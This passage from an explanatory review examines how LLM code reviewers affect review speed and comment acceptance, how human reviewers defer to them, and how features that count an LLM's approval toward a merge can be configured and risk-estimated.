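*From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) has the largest record. It covers 1.02 million reviewed pull requests in 207 GitHub projects from May 2022 to February 2026, and divides each project's history into three periods. The second period began when an LLM reviewer first took part in a review, and the third when a review agent first did, so the dates differ between projects. Every project had more than 400 reviewed pull requests in each period.

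The researchers also grouped the projects by how they adopted the tools. They measured speed as days from opening a pull request to the final decision, per thousand changed lines.

| Way of adopting LLM reviewers | Share of projects | Changes with an LLM reviewer, second period | Changes with an agent, third period | Days per 1,000 lines, first period | Difference by third period |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
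| Gradual | 46% | 8% | 36% | 8.5 | −2.5 |
| Early and heavy | 22% | 91% | 93% | 5.4 | −0.1 (not significant) |
| Little use until agents arrived | 32% | 19% | 76% | 10.4 | −4.5 |

Dividing the time to a decision by the size of the change allows for the extra time that large changes need, but the measure can also improve just because changes get larger. If a typical change grows from 100 lines to 200 and still takes a day, the measure falls from 10 days per thousand lines to 5, although nobody decided any sooner. The share of changes above 500 lines stayed flat, and fewer changes waited more than two days for a decision, which suggests that at least part of the gain is real.

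Zhong and colleagues then used regression to hold constant the type and size of the change, the amount of discussion, and the experience of the author and reviewers. In the gradual group, the predicted chance of a slow review was 37% lower when an agent commented first and 50% lower when several agents took part, compared with reviews by people alone. Among the early, heavy adopters, the chance was 37 to 39% higher under the same arrangements. These associations may not be caused by the agents, because all 207 projects adopted LLM reviewers, which left no comparison group, and the tools that authors used to write code were changing over the same years.

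Faster decisions may also mean that people read less. In 75 to 95% of reviews that an agent started or that involved several agents, an agent posted a summary of the change and a person then replied with one short comment. One person replied, "I cannot reproduce the bug, but the change looks very reasonable to me", and the change was merged.

### A measure of quality that counts no bugs

The study found no matching improvement in review quality, which it measured by six "review smells" adapted from Doğan and Tüzün, which are signs of a poor process. The measure does not include defects, reverts or incidents. A change has a smell if the decision takes more than two days, if it exceeds 500 lines, or if it goes through more than three rounds of requested edits. It also has one if its description is empty or lacks context, if nobody except the author reviewed it, or if one reviewer handles at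 least half of the author's changes ("review buddies").

Only the early, heavy adopters had a significant rise in smells overall. Before LLM reviewers arrived, 83.6% of their changes had at least one smell. That share rose by 8.0 percentage points in the second period and was still 4.4 points above the starting level in the third. The increase came from "review buddies", the smell in which the same reviewer keeps reviewing the same author's changes. Among people, such pairing may narrow the range of views an author hears. But a project that runs the same LLM on every change gives all its authors the same reviewer, so much of the rise may just reflect the tool's adoption.

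The definition of unreviewed changes has the opposite flaw, because a change stops counting as unreviewed as soon as an LLM comments on it, even if no person looks at it. The results therefore show that LLM reviewers did not fix the other problems in the process. The results are only weak evidence of whether LLM reviewers increased or reduced bugs.

### How often developers act on the comments

*Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (Lin, Liang and colleagues, 2026) examined 31,073 comments that CodeRabbit's review agent made in 239 open-source repositories, together with the developers' replies. Developers rejected 56.3% of the comments, accepted 36.4%, and referred the remaining 7.3% to colleagues. The acceptance rate rose by about half a percentage point a month between September 2023 and September 2025.

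These figures cover only comments that somebody answered. CodeRabbit had left 332,693 comments on code in those repositories, and more than 90% of them got no reply. The acceptance rate would be 94% if developers had silently acted on every unanswered comment, and 3% if they had ignored them all. Rejections are probably over-represented among the replies, because a developer who refuses a suggestion often explains why, while one who agrees can just edit the code. The sorting also favoured rejection, because GPT-5.1 classified most of the replies and was told to count a reply as a rejection unless the developer agreed with the suggestion, meant to act on it, or tagged a colleague.

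In 58% of the rejections, the developer treated the comment as invalid, usually because the problem did not exist. These false positives made up about 24% of all answered comments, though developers may sometimes have dismissed a real bug. In one case, CodeRabbit warned that a page would request more results forever, and the developer replied that the server decides whether there is another page. In the other 42% of rejections, the comment was valid, but the developer had knowingly accepted the tradeoff, for instance in a prototype, or disagreed as a matter of taste.

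The figure is much higher by a looser measure, the share of comment threads that someone marked as resolved on GitHub. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) reports rates of 72.9% for Copilot, 67.2% for Cursor and 54.8% for Codex, across 54,713 comments in 341 Python repositories. But marking a thread as resolved takes one click and requires no edit, so developers may have dismissed some of these suggestions. The measure also misses some accepted suggestions. The researchers read 470 discussions that were still unresolved and found that the developer had accepted the suggestion in 114 of them.

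*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) used the strictest test of adoption and applied it to human reviewers as well as agents. Among comments that contained replacement code, it counted a suggestion as adopted only if a later edit moved the code closer to it and the edit survived into the merged version. Fixing the problem in another way did not count. In 300 open-source projects, code authors adopted 16.6% of agents' suggestions and 56.5% of people's. The gap was smaller under a looser test that accepted any related edit. Among comments on code written by people, 24.5% of those from agents and 47.6% of those from human reviewers led to an edit without further discussion.

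The comparison may make human reviewers look somewhat better than they are. They attached replacement code to 21% of their threads, compared with 57% for agents, and may have done so mainly when the fix was obvious.

### Two earlier deployments

The same disagreement between measures appears in two deployments from 2023 and 2024, both using models now well out of date. At the appliance maker Beko, 238 practitioners had access to a reviewer built on GPT-4. *Automated Code Review In Practice* (Cihan, Haratian and colleagues, 2024) covers three projects with 4,335 pull requests, 1,568 of which received automated reviews. Beko required pull request authors to label what they had done with each automated comment, and they labelled 73.8% as resolved. Human comments from before the tool had no such labels, so there is no human rate to compare this with.

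*Impact of LLM-based Review Comment Generation in Practice* (Olewicki, Da Silva and colleagues, 2024) reports on 59 reviewers at Mozilla and the games company Ubisoft who, over six weeks, saw LLM-generated comments and decided whether to pass them on to the code's author. They accepted only 8.1% of the comments at Mozilla and 7.2% at Ubisoft, and marked another 14.6% and 20.5%, respectively, as useful tips. At Ubisoft, authors later revised the code in question after 74% of accepted LLM comments and 73% of human comments.

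| Study | Comments counted | What counted as success | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olewicki and colleagues | All that reviewers assessed | A reviewer passed the comment on | 7–8% |
| Zhong and colleagues, *Human-AI Synergy* | Those with replacement code | Similar code reached the merged version | 16.6% |
| Lin and colleagues | Those that got a reply | The reply accepted the suggestion | 36.4% |
| Cynthia and colleagues | All comments on code | Someone marked the thread as resolved | 55–73% |
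| Cihan and colleagues | Those under the labelling policy | The author chose the label "resolved" | 73.8% |

The models and projects differ as well, so the table cannot rank the tools.

### What companies report about their own reviewers

OpenAI runs its Codex reviewer on every internal pull request. According to Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, authors change their code after 52.7% of its comments. The company trained and sells the reviewer, so it has an interest in a good result, but the post is candid about how it achieved the figure. OpenAI accepted somewhat lower recall in exchange for fewer false alarms, on the ground that developers stop using a noisy tool. The reviewer should choose findings that maximise

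P(correct) × C(saved) − C(verification) − P(incorrect) × C(false alarm)

where P is a probability and C an amount of benefit or cost. Suppose that checking a finding takes the author 10 minutes, a false alarm wastes another 5, and a correct warning saves an hour of later repair. The finding is worth posting if it has more than a 23% chance of being correct. If the bug would take only 15 minutes to repair later, the threshold rises to 75%, and the reviewer should keep quiet about a minor bug that is 70% likely to be real. In the terms of signal detection theory, OpenAI deliberately moved the criterion toward silence. That should raise the share of comments that authors act on while letting more bugs through.

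Codex commented on 36% of the changes that it had written without human help. Authors acted on 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of its comments on people's changes. OpenAI takes the similar rates as a sign that the reviewer remains effective on its own model's code. But Codex made no comment on the other 64% of the changes it had written, and if it overlooks the same problems when reviewing as when writing, the missed bugs will be in code that it passed without comment. Trębacz and colleagues also write that merged changes now need fewer follow-up bug fixes, which is the most relevant outcome in the post, but they give no figures for it.

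Anthropic, which also sells its reviewer, counts errors instead of acceptances. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports that the company's engineers marked less than 1% of findings as incorrect. That figure depends on engineers marking the wrong findings, since any they ignored would not count as incorrect. The reviewer reported findings in 84% of changes above 1,000 lines and 31% of those below 50. ITPro's *Anthropic says ‘code review has become a bottleneck’* adds that the share of the company's pull requests with "substantive" comments rose from 16% to 54%. Since engineers disputed so few findings, some of the additional comments must have caught bugs that people would have missed, but the number of comments doesn't show how many bugs remained.

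Reports about speed are mixed. Atlassian credits its own review tool with cutting pull request time by 30.8%. At Beko, which adapted an open-source tool, average closure time rose from 5 hours 52 minutes to 8 hours 20 minutes. Four of the paper's eight authors worked there, so they had little reason to exaggerate the delay. However, the trend differed between Beko's projects, and the before-and-after comparison cannot rule out other causes. The compulsory labels also gave pull request authors extra work. *The Impact of Large Language Models (LLMs) on Code Review Process* (Collante, Abedu and colleagues, 2025) found that, in an earlier open-source sample, pull requests closed in a median of 9 hours when people had consulted a GPT model and 23 hours when they had not. Developers chose when to ask for that help, and may have done so on changes that were quicker to finish anyway.

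### Comments about bugs and comments about maintainability

Many LLM reviewers concentrate on bugs, whereas only 13 to 31% of the comments, findings or edits in the human records were about defects or the program's behaviour. For CodeRabbit, that share was 75.9% and grew by 0.7 percentage points a month. It was 79% at Mozilla and 85% at Ubisoft, partly because the prompt told the model to look for bugs and discard comments about documentation and tests.

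The mix of comments varies by product. About 88% of the resolved comments from Cursor and Codex were about missing or wrongly implemented functions, compared with 18% of Copilot's. Copilot commented more often on documentation and on other ways to write the code, so its mix was closer to that of human reviewers. A team that replaced its human reviewers with Cursor would probably get far fewer comments about code that works but is hard to maintain.

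Agents also ask fewer questions than human reviewers. In Zhong and colleagues' sample of conversations, human reviewers asked about purpose or context in 31% of their opening comments on code written by people. Agents reported a defect or proposed an improvement in more than 95% of their comments.

In 2024, reviewers at Mozilla and Ubisoft accepted about 5% of functional comments, which point out bugs, and 18% of comments about refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does). A claim about a bug is easier to get wrong because it depends on what the program does with particular values, often in files the model has not seen. The gap has disappeared in the newer data. Developers rejected 56.2% of CodeRabbit's functional comments and 56.7% of the others, though for different reasons. They dismissed 36% of the functional comments as invalid, compared with 25% of the maintainability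 comments, which they more often rejected because they disagreed about design or style.

For both human and LLM reviewers, the share of comments that are about bugs does not measure the share of bugs they catch, so these figures cannot show that LLM reviewers catch more bugs than people do.

### What acceptance leaves out

An acceptance rate covers only the comments a reviewer made, so it doesn't measure the faults the reviewer approved without comment. For example, two hypothetical reviewers, C and D, each examine 1,000 changes and object to 100 of them, and authors rightly accept 60 of each reviewer's objections. Both have an acceptance rate of 60%, but among the 900 changes that drew no objection, C missed 18 faulty ones and D missed 180.

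| | Reviewer C | Reviewer D |
|---|---|---|
| Objections accepted | 60% | 60% |
| Faulty changes flagged | 60 of 78 (77%) | 60 of 240 (25%) |
| Sound changes flagged | 40 of 922 (4.3%) | 40 of 760 (5.3%) |
| Sensitivity d′ | 2.45 | 0.95 |
| Criterion c | 0.49 | 1.15 |

D is much worse at telling faulty changes from sound ones and is much more inclined to approve, yet a dashboard of accepted comments would show no difference. The acceptance rate indicates whether comments are worth an author's time, but a company can raise it by tuning its reviewer to report only the most obvious problems.

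Filters could have the same effect. Lin and colleagues trained small models to predict which CodeRabbit comments developers would reject, and propose using them to withhold those comments. The best model reached an F1 score of 76%. A filter trained on developers' reactions would also learn to suppress the kinds of correct findings that developers tend to dismiss.

### Linking approvals to later failures

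To measure approval bias in daily use, a team would have to record the LLM reviewer's verdict on every change, including cases where it posted nothing or its run failed, along with the model and its instructions. The team would then link each merged change to any revert, bug fix or incident within a set period, such as six months. It would also need a comparison group of similarly risky changes approved by people, preferably with changes assigned at random to human or LLM review. Finally, it would have to check a sample of the LLM's objections to estimate how many were mistaken.

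Nobody seems to have published such a record. The closest is at Rewind, which backs up other companies' data and lets an LLM reviewer approve some low-risk changes. *Review is the bottleneck now* (North, 2026) describes a system that logs every verdict and checks whether incident reports refer to a change the LLM had approved. Rewind also plans to compare the revert rates of LLM-approved and human-approved changes every quarter. So far it has linked no reverts or incidents to the LLM's approvals.

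That result covers only two weeks, and the verdicts had no effect on merging during the first. At about 40 merges a day and an approval rate of about 40%, the LLM could have approved only about 220 changes. If an event has not occurred in n independent cases, its true rate could still plausibly be as high as about 3/n, or 1.4% here. Many of the changes were also routine version updates to internal libraries, and some bugs take longer than two weeks to surface.

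In a larger sample, from the messaging company Customer.io, Bates reports no production incidents after 500 LLM-approved changes (*How we taught AI to approve pull requests (not just review them)*). That result is compatible with a true incident rate of up to 0.6%. Incidents are only the most serious failures, so the count would exclude a bug that the team noticed and quietly fixed the next day.

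Intercom's *AI is approving our pull requests* reports that more than 19% of pull requests at the company, which makes customer-service software, merge without a human reviewer. North quotes the company's revert rates for its backend code as 0.53% for AI-written changes and 5.39% for human-written ones. These rates group changes by who wrote them, so they do not show how LLM-approved changes fared. People may also have kept the harder work for themselves, which could explain some of the difference. North also repeats Intercom's observation that people had approved every change behind its past outages, but this would necessarily be true if people approved all changes at the time.

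At Intercom, downtime from breaking changes fell by 35% while the number of deployments doubled. Rootly, which sells incident management software, credits safeguards at deployment rather than the LLM's reviews. A system that undoes a bad release within minutes would reduce downtime even if the LLM had approved the fault, so judging the reviewer requires counting reverts as well as outages.

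## Human reviewers working with an LLM's review

When an LLM reviews a change first, the next person to open it usually sees the LLM's comments beside the code. Someone who only works through those comments can remove bad ones but will not find what the LLM missed, so the project gets a second check only if that person still searches the whole change. Yang and colleagues' estimate that people and the best agent would together catch 82.1% of the bugs in CRBugBench assumes that people search just as well when they can see the agent's findings. The few experiments on this suggest that they don't, though the main ones used models that are now badly outdated.

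### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated judgement instead of searching for oneself. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) recounts that Mosier and colleagues, who named the bias, divided the resulting mistakes into two kinds. A commission error is abandoning a correct judgement because the system gives a wrong one, and an omission error is missing a problem that the system did not flag.

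Both errors could happen with the online shop's discount change. Suppose the reviewer suspects that `None` will break the billing code, but the LLM comments that every caller handles `None`. A reviewer who drops the suspicion because of that comment makes a commission error. If the LLM only proposes a clearer function name, and the reviewer therefore never opens the billing file, the reviewer makes an omission error.

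Commission errors are easier to measure than omission errors. Researchers record a person's first judgement, show them wrong advice, and count how many correct judgements change. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) describes this method for pathology. Measuring omission errors requires a comparison group that works without the system, because people miss about half of the defects in code anyway.

People also defer more when checking takes more work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data using suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if the correction took extra effort or if they thought well of AI. In code review, checking one comment can require tracing a value through several files.

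The opposite mistake is to ignore a useful system, often after too many false alarms. In *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025), a developer describes getting so many false positives that "you miss the real issues because you start ignoring the feedback".

### What a colleague's comment does

Human reviewers have always seen each other's comments, so some influence is normal. In *Primers or Reminders?*, Spadini, Çalikli and Bacchelli (2020) tested whether seeing one comment narrows the next reviewer's search. They had 85 people, most of them professional programmers, look for bugs in one of two Java changes. Each change contained three bugs, two of the same kind and one of a different kind. Some participants saw an earlier reviewer's comment correctly identifying one of the two similar bugs, and the others saw no comments.

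Some of the bugs were null bugs, which crash the program when a value is missing, much as `None` does in the shop. The others were corner-case bugs, which give a wrong result for an unusual input.

| Bug still to find | Found by those who saw the comment | Found by those who did not |
|---|---|---|
| Change 1, comment on a null bug: the other null bug | 13 of 21 (62%) | 2 of 17 (12%) |
| Change 1: the corner-case bug | 14 of 21 (67%) | 14 of 17 (82%) |
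| Change 2, comment on a corner-case bug: the other corner-case bug | 10 of 22 (45%) | 8 of 25 (32%) |
| Change 2: the null bug | 13 of 22 (59%) | 16 of 25 (64%) |

Only the first difference is statistically significant. In the first change, the null bugs concerned values passed in from elsewhere, which reviewers often assume the calling code has checked. The comment reminded them to question that assumption. Spadini and colleagues found no sign that comments distract reviewers from other bugs, and saw no reason to hide the comments.

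However, the experiment was too small to rule out that seeing a comment distracts reviewers from other bugs. Across both code changes, 63% of reviewers who saw a comment found the other kind of bug, compared with 71% of those who did not see one. The true effect could plausibly range from a loss of 28 percentage points to a gain of 11. The comment was also short and correct, whereas an LLM may leave a long list of comments of mixed quality.

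### Professional developers with a GPT-4 review

Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, tested such lists on 29 developers and recorded over 50 hours of their work. The developers reviewed Java or Python programs of 75 to 528 lines, in which the researchers had planted 48 issues. About two thirds to three quarters of these concerned maintainability, and the rest were functional bugs.

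The analysis covered 24 reviews in each of three conditions. In the first, developers worked from scratch. In the second, they started from a review by GPT-4, whose comments they could keep, edit or delete. In the third, they started from a review that listed every planted issue. The researchers wrote that review themselves, asked GPT-4 to rephrase it, and told participants it was generated automatically.

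| | From scratch | GPT-4 review | Complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issues in the supplied review (mean) | none supplied | 8.8 | 4.0 |
| Supplied issues that developers kept (mean) | none supplied | 7.1 | 4.0 |
| Issues in the final review (mean) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Planted issues in the final review (median) | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Total time in minutes (mean / median) | 42 / 37 | 56 / 42 | 57 / 50 |
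| Confidence from 1 to 5 (mean) | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

GPT-4's reviews contained 42% of the planted issues on average. When developers started from those reviews, their final reviews contained 50%, no more than reviews written from scratch. If they had kept the issues GPT-4 found and found the others at the same rate as when working alone, the final reviews should have contained about 71% (1 − 0.58 × 0.50). GPT-4 missed, for example, a serious bug in a number converter, which used base 8 instead of base 16 for hexadecimal numbers.

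This may be because developers stopped searching once they had a list, or because GPT-4 found only the easy issues that they would have found anyway. Tufano and colleagues favour the first explanation, because developers who started from a supplied review mostly commented on the lines it mentioned. Reviews from scratch covered 484 different lines, compared with 371 for reviews that started from GPT-4's. Some of that difference is to be expected, since everyone who reviewed a given program with GPT-4's help started with the same comments and kept most of them. But these developers also added fewer issues of their own, about 4.7 per review compared with 7.7 in reviews from scratch. Both explanations may be partly true.

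The extra issues in the GPT-4 condition were mostly minor. Two outside developers rated severity from 1 to 3. The planted issues averaged 2.2, the other issues that people found unaided averaged 1.8, and GPT-4's other issues averaged 1.6. The researchers therefore concluded that the LLM's help produced more low-severity findings but no more high-severity ones. The raters' agreement was only modest, so the ranking is rough.

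Developers kept an average of 89% of the issues in each GPT-4 review. Zhong and colleagues found that code authors in open-source projects adopted only 16.6% of agents' code suggestions, but adopting a suggestion means changing the code, whereas a reviewer can keep a comment with no effort. It is also unclear whether the developers agreed with the comments they kept or deferred to them, because nobody established how many were wrong.

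None of the time differences was statistically significant, and the results provide no evidence that an LLM's review saves reviewers time. Even a complete and correct list takes time to read and check. The sample was also too small to rule out that GPT-4's help halved or doubled the odds of finding a planted issue. The GPT-4 of that period, given a one-sentence prompt, was a much weaker reviewer than current agents.

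### A trained critic that helped

An OpenAI experiment from the same year had a better result. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a model trained to criticise code that ChatGPT had written. Contractors planted subtle bugs in ChatGPT's answers, described each bug as though they had caught it in review, and then rated several critiques of the altered code. The researchers trained a second model to predict these ratings, and trained CriticGPT to write critiques that the second model scored highly.

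In the test, contractors with a median of five years' Python experience wrote critiques of short programs. They could run the code and typically spent about 50 minutes on each one. Some started with CriticGPT's comments already filled in. Other contractors then compared the critiques without knowing who or what had written them.

People who started from CriticGPT's comments wrote substantially more comprehensive critiques than people working alone, but their critiques also contained more trivial complaints and invented bugs. Their critiques were no more comprehensive than CriticGPT's own but contained fewer invented bugs. They often deleted the model's comments and less often added their own. They therefore improved the critiques mainly by removing comments, and there is little sign that they found bugs the model had missed.

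In both experiments, people kept many of the LLM's comments and added relatively little. CriticGPT caught many more planted bugs than the contractors did, so people who kept its findings did better than they would have alone. But GPT-4's reviews contained fewer of the planted issues than developers found alone. McAleese and colleagues also had people rate how comprehensive the reviews were, while Tufano and colleagues counted planted issues. OpenAI's programs were short pieces of LLM-written code with no other files to search, and its unaided contractors wrote few comments, which left more room for improvement.

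As with any two reviewers, a bug escapes only if both miss it. If the person keeps all of the LLM's correct findings, the share that escapes is the LLM's miss rate times the person's miss rate on the remaining bugs:

| | LLM misses 58% (GPT-4 in Tufano and colleagues' experiment) | LLM misses 28% (Claude Opus 5 on CRBugBench) |
|---|---|---|
| Person misses 50% of the remaining bugs | 29% | 14% |
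| Person misses 80% of them | 46% | 22% |
| Person adds nothing | 58% | 28% |

The human miss rates are illustrative. A reviewer who misses 50% of bugs alone would miss more by relying entirely on the weaker LLM, but fewer by relying on the stronger one. A team with a good LLM reviewer could therefore see fewer escaped bugs even if its human reviewers had stopped searching. But those reviewers would no longer catch bugs the LLM misses, including any it misses because it shares a blind spot with the model that wrote the code.

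### Newer experiments, and the silent review

Newer studies examine how people judge LLM-written material, but not how they search a change after an LLM has reviewed it. In *The Effect of Complexity and Provenance on Code Review Decisions*, Singh, Sovrano and colleagues (2026) asked 385 participants to review a change and to accept or reject a suggested revision, which was sometimes wrong. People accepted wrong revisions more often when the code was complex, which is where a team most needs a second opinion. Labelling the revision as AI-written or human-written had no statistically supported effect, although Khojah and colleagues found that reviewers look longer at code labelled as LLM-written.

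In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026), 86 Python programmers judged LLM-written assertions about what code does. They were right about 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, and were similarly confident in both cases. This is one of the few human experiments that give both error rates. If an incorrect assertion counts as the fault, the hit rate H is 0.49 and the false-alarm rate F is 0.26, so d′ is about 0.6 and c is about +0.3, which indicates a lean toward acceptance. Programmers might be just as lenient toward assertions written by people, and judging one assertion is a narrower task than reviewing a code change.

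Reviewers may also become more lenient with experience. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed changes written by coding agents on GitHub in 2025. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 per review in the first tenth to 0.79 in the last tenth. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over the period.

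Yu and colleagues think habituation is the most likely explanation, because the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also cut their comments most. But better code would produce the same pattern, since reviewers approve good changes and comment on them less. The agents received updates during those months, and the researchers had no measure of code quality. Their statistical attempt to separate the effect of experience from that of time is also fragile, because each reviewer gains experience as time passes.

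None of these studies tests what happens when the LLM posts nothing on a buggy change or judges it ready to merge, and no other code-review experiment seems to have isolated that case. One of Tufano and colleagues' GPT-4 reviews listed no issues in a Python stopwatch program that had four planted ones, but they did not analyse it separately, and very few people can have seen it.

It would be reasonable for reviewers to relax somewhat when an LLM flags nothing in a change. If 10 of 100 changes are faulty, and the LLM flags 7 of those and 9 of the 90 sound ones, then only 3 of the 84 unflagged changes are faulty, so the risk has fallen from 10% to 3.6%. But those three faults will reach the codebase unless a person finds them, and they are probably harder to see than the seven the LLM caught.

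To measure the effect, researchers could randomly give reviewers no LLM review, an empty one, or an explicit approval, for both faulty and sound changes. The rates at which reviewers approve faulty changes and reject sound ones would show whether an LLM's approval only shifts their criterion for approving changes or also lowers their sensitivity to faults, perhaps because they stop looking closely.

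### Who should review first

Tufano and colleagues recommend that people review the code before seeing the LLM's findings. They did not test this order, and the best evidence for it comes from other fields. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research finding that people over-rely on an AI less when they are asked to decide before seeing its recommendation. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) adds that deciding first takes more effort.

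McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training examples that one person had rated flawless. When it reported a problem, people reviewed the example again with the critique, and in 24% of these cases the problem substantially lowered the rating. Second raters working without critiques gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of "flawless" examples. The comparison favours CriticGPT, because the first group saw only examples in which it had reported a problem. Most of the examples were not code.

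Reviewers who review the code before seeing the LLM's review spend time writing up problems it has already found, when many teams are struggling with the volume of changes. The survey in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) found that using AI review was not associated with less difficulty in keeping up with that volume, and an extra step would not help. Developers may also resist reviewing first. In a field experiment with two versions of an assistant, they generally preferred the one that offered the LLM's review upfront to the one that waited for their questions, although their preference depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was.

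Spadini and colleagues' result is a reason not to permanently hide the LLM's comments. A reviewer who learns from the LLM about one null bug may find another, but only by going back to the code. In a two-stage review, the reviewer could save their own findings, then read the LLM's and search the code again for problems of the same kind.

Some teams have the LLM review the code before the author submits it, so the author can fix what it finds. The human reviewer then has no list of comments to direct their attention, but may still review less carefully because they know the change has passed a check.

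The saved findings also let a team estimate how many bugs both reviewers missed. If the person finds six bugs and the LLM finds eight, with four in common, the LLM has found two thirds of the person's bugs. If it also found two thirds of all bugs, there are about 12, and the two reviewers together have found 10. The true total is probably higher, because some bugs are hard for both to find. The estimate works only if the person searches before seeing the LLM's list. A team without time to do this on every change could hide the LLM's review until the person has finished on only some of them. Hiding it on the riskiest changes would protect the human check, and hiding it on a random sample of the rest would show how much that check still finds.

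## Counting an LLM's approval toward a merge

A person who reads a change after an LLM can still catch what the LLM missed, but when the LLM's approval meets the approval requirement for merging, a change may reach the codebase without a second person opening it. GitHub has allowed this since September 2026 and Anthropic since November. Neither company appears to have published how often these approvals are wrong, so a team has to estimate the risk from studies of other tasks or measure it on its own code.

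### What Copilot may approve

Copilot's assessment of a change counts as an approval toward a merge only if administrators allow it. An enterprise can turn these approvals off everywhere or leave the choice to its organisations. An organisation can turn them on or off for all its repositories, allow them only in selected ones, or let each repository decide. A repository's administrators can also limit them to certain file paths. GitHub still has the feature in public preview.

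If the author pushes new commits after Copilot approves, GitHub dismisses the approval "just like a human reviewer's". This should prevent unreviewed late edits of the kind Gön and colleagues found in human reviews. However, according to GitHub's *Approving a pull request with required reviews*, a new commit cancels earlier approvals only if the repository is set to dismiss stale reviews. It is unclear whether Copilot's approvals depend on the same setting, so it is safer to turn it on.

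GitHub does not let authors approve their own pull requests, and someone who assigns a task to Copilot's coding agent cannot approve the resulting change. These rules make an uninvolved person look at the code, but if an LLM's approval counts, it can meet the requirement without that person. A team can keep a person involved where it matters by requiring approvals from named teams for chosen files and folders, a feature described in GitHub's *Required review by specific teams now available in rulesets* (2025).

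GitHub's *Copilot code review* (2026) reports that, since November, Copilot's "balanced effort" reviews have used three models to review a change and another to combine their findings. The announcement does not name the models or explain what happens when only one of them reports a problem. If the combining model drops such findings, the review will contain fewer false alarms but also miss some real bugs. On CRBugBench, the benchmark of historical bugs, a similar arrangement found slightly more bugs than one review by GPT-5.6 Sol, but no more than three reviews by that model alone.

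The same update lets users report approval assessments they disagree with. GitHub could use these reports to count some errors, but the count would not include approvals of bugs that nobody has noticed.

### Anthropic's policy file

Anthropic's equivalent is part of Claude Ship, a set of three agents. One reviews changes, another repairs failed checks and works through review comments, and the third, Claude Approvals, determines who still has to approve and can approve changes itself (Cornelißen, *Claude Ship*, 2026). The repair and approval agents are in public beta.

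A team writes its approval rules in a file called `.claude/approvals.yml`. Each rule specifies some paths, how many people must approve (the "seats"), and whether Claude may approve or only comment. If several rules apply to a change, the strictest one counts. The online shop might write this policy:

```yaml
version: 1
mode: observe
rules:
  - purpose: "Billing takes two people."
    paths: ["billing/**"]
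    verdict: { claude: comments, seats: 2 }
  - purpose: "Claude may approve everything else."
    paths: ["**"]
    verdict: { claude: approves, seats: 1 }
```

In observe mode, Claude only reports what the policy would decide. Once the shop enforces the policy, the discount change could merge without a second person seeing it. The function `discount_for` is outside the billing folder, so only the second rule applies. The author can be the one person that rule requires, and if GitHub requires one approval, Claude's can be that approval. Copilot's path limits have the same weakness, because a path identifies the edited file but not the code that depends on it.

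Anthropic's *Claude Approvals* warns that a rule letting Claude approve changes does not start a code review, so Claude can approve a change that nothing has reviewed unless the team makes a passed review a condition. The approvals check blocks merges only if the team makes it required in GitHub. Rules can depend on the number of changed lines, who opened the change, or another model's judgement of its risk, but not on test results, which need their own required check.

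Claude reads the policy from the default branch, so a pull request cannot loosen the rules for its own approval. Osmani (2026), in *A practical guide to shipping with Claude Code*, writes that the `/ship` command, which opens a pull request and works on the problems reviewers find, will not commit edits to the `.claude/` or `.github/` directories. But anyone who can merge a policy file into the default branch can turn Claude Approvals on, so a team should give that file its strictest rule.

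Smaller vendors offer similar controls. *Auto-approval* in cubic is off by default. Greptile lets a team set the highest risk level its reviewer may approve, but it never approves critical-risk changes automatically.

### How many faults would get through

A simple product gives the expected number of faults that an LLM approver lets through:

escaped faults = changes × share that are faulty × false-acceptance rate

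Suppose a team submits 1,000 changes, of which 100 are faulty. The result depends heavily on which study supplies the false-acceptance rate:

| Source of the rate | Faults accepted or missed | Escaped faults |
|---|---|---|
| Six LLMs on faulty small programs | 1.0% | 1 |
| Claude Opus 5 on CRBugBench | 28.1% | 28 |
| Three LLMs judging patches for real issues | 40–66% | 40–66 |

The 1% rate comes from short programs with written requirements and mostly obvious faults, so it is far too optimistic for ordinary changes. The 28.1% rate comes from real projects, but it measures missed bugs rather than approvals. Opus 5 reported about six findings per change, so even when it missed a bug, it might have withheld approval because of a different problem. A reviewer can also report a bug, judge it minor and approve anyway. The 40–66% rates come from verdicts, but those models could not search the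 repository. None of the three studies tested Copilot's or Claude's decisions to approve.

Mistakes in the other direction matter less here than in most tests. If the LLM declines to approve a sound change, a person reviews it, as they would have done before. An approver should therefore object readily. Take an LLM with a sensitivity d′ of 2, and suppose an escaped fault does 20 times as much harm as an unnecessary human review. If 10% of changes are faulty, the formula for the best criterion gives

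c = ln(9 / 20) / 2 = −0.40

With that criterion, the LLM approves 8 of the 100 faulty changes and sends 27% of the sound ones to people. With a neutral criterion of 0, it would approve 16 of the faulty changes.

OpenAI tuned its Codex reviewer to comment less, to avoid false alarms. That is sensible for comments, but a model that used the same threshold to approve changes would approve too readily. A team that wants both useful comments and safe approvals may need two thresholds for the same model, one for posting a finding and a stricter one for approving the change.

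### Replacing a person or adding a reviewer

On CRBugBench, Claude Opus 5 missed about 20% of the bugs that people had caught before the merge, and reported about 64% of those that had escaped. If the LLM replaces the human reviewer, the team catches that 64% but misses the 20% that a person would have caught. If people keep reviewing as well as they did before, the team catches the additional bugs without missing any it used to catch.

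Suppose people would catch 60 of 100 faults on their own:

| Arrangement | Escaped faults |
|---|---|
| People alone | 40 |
| The LLM replaces people | 27 |
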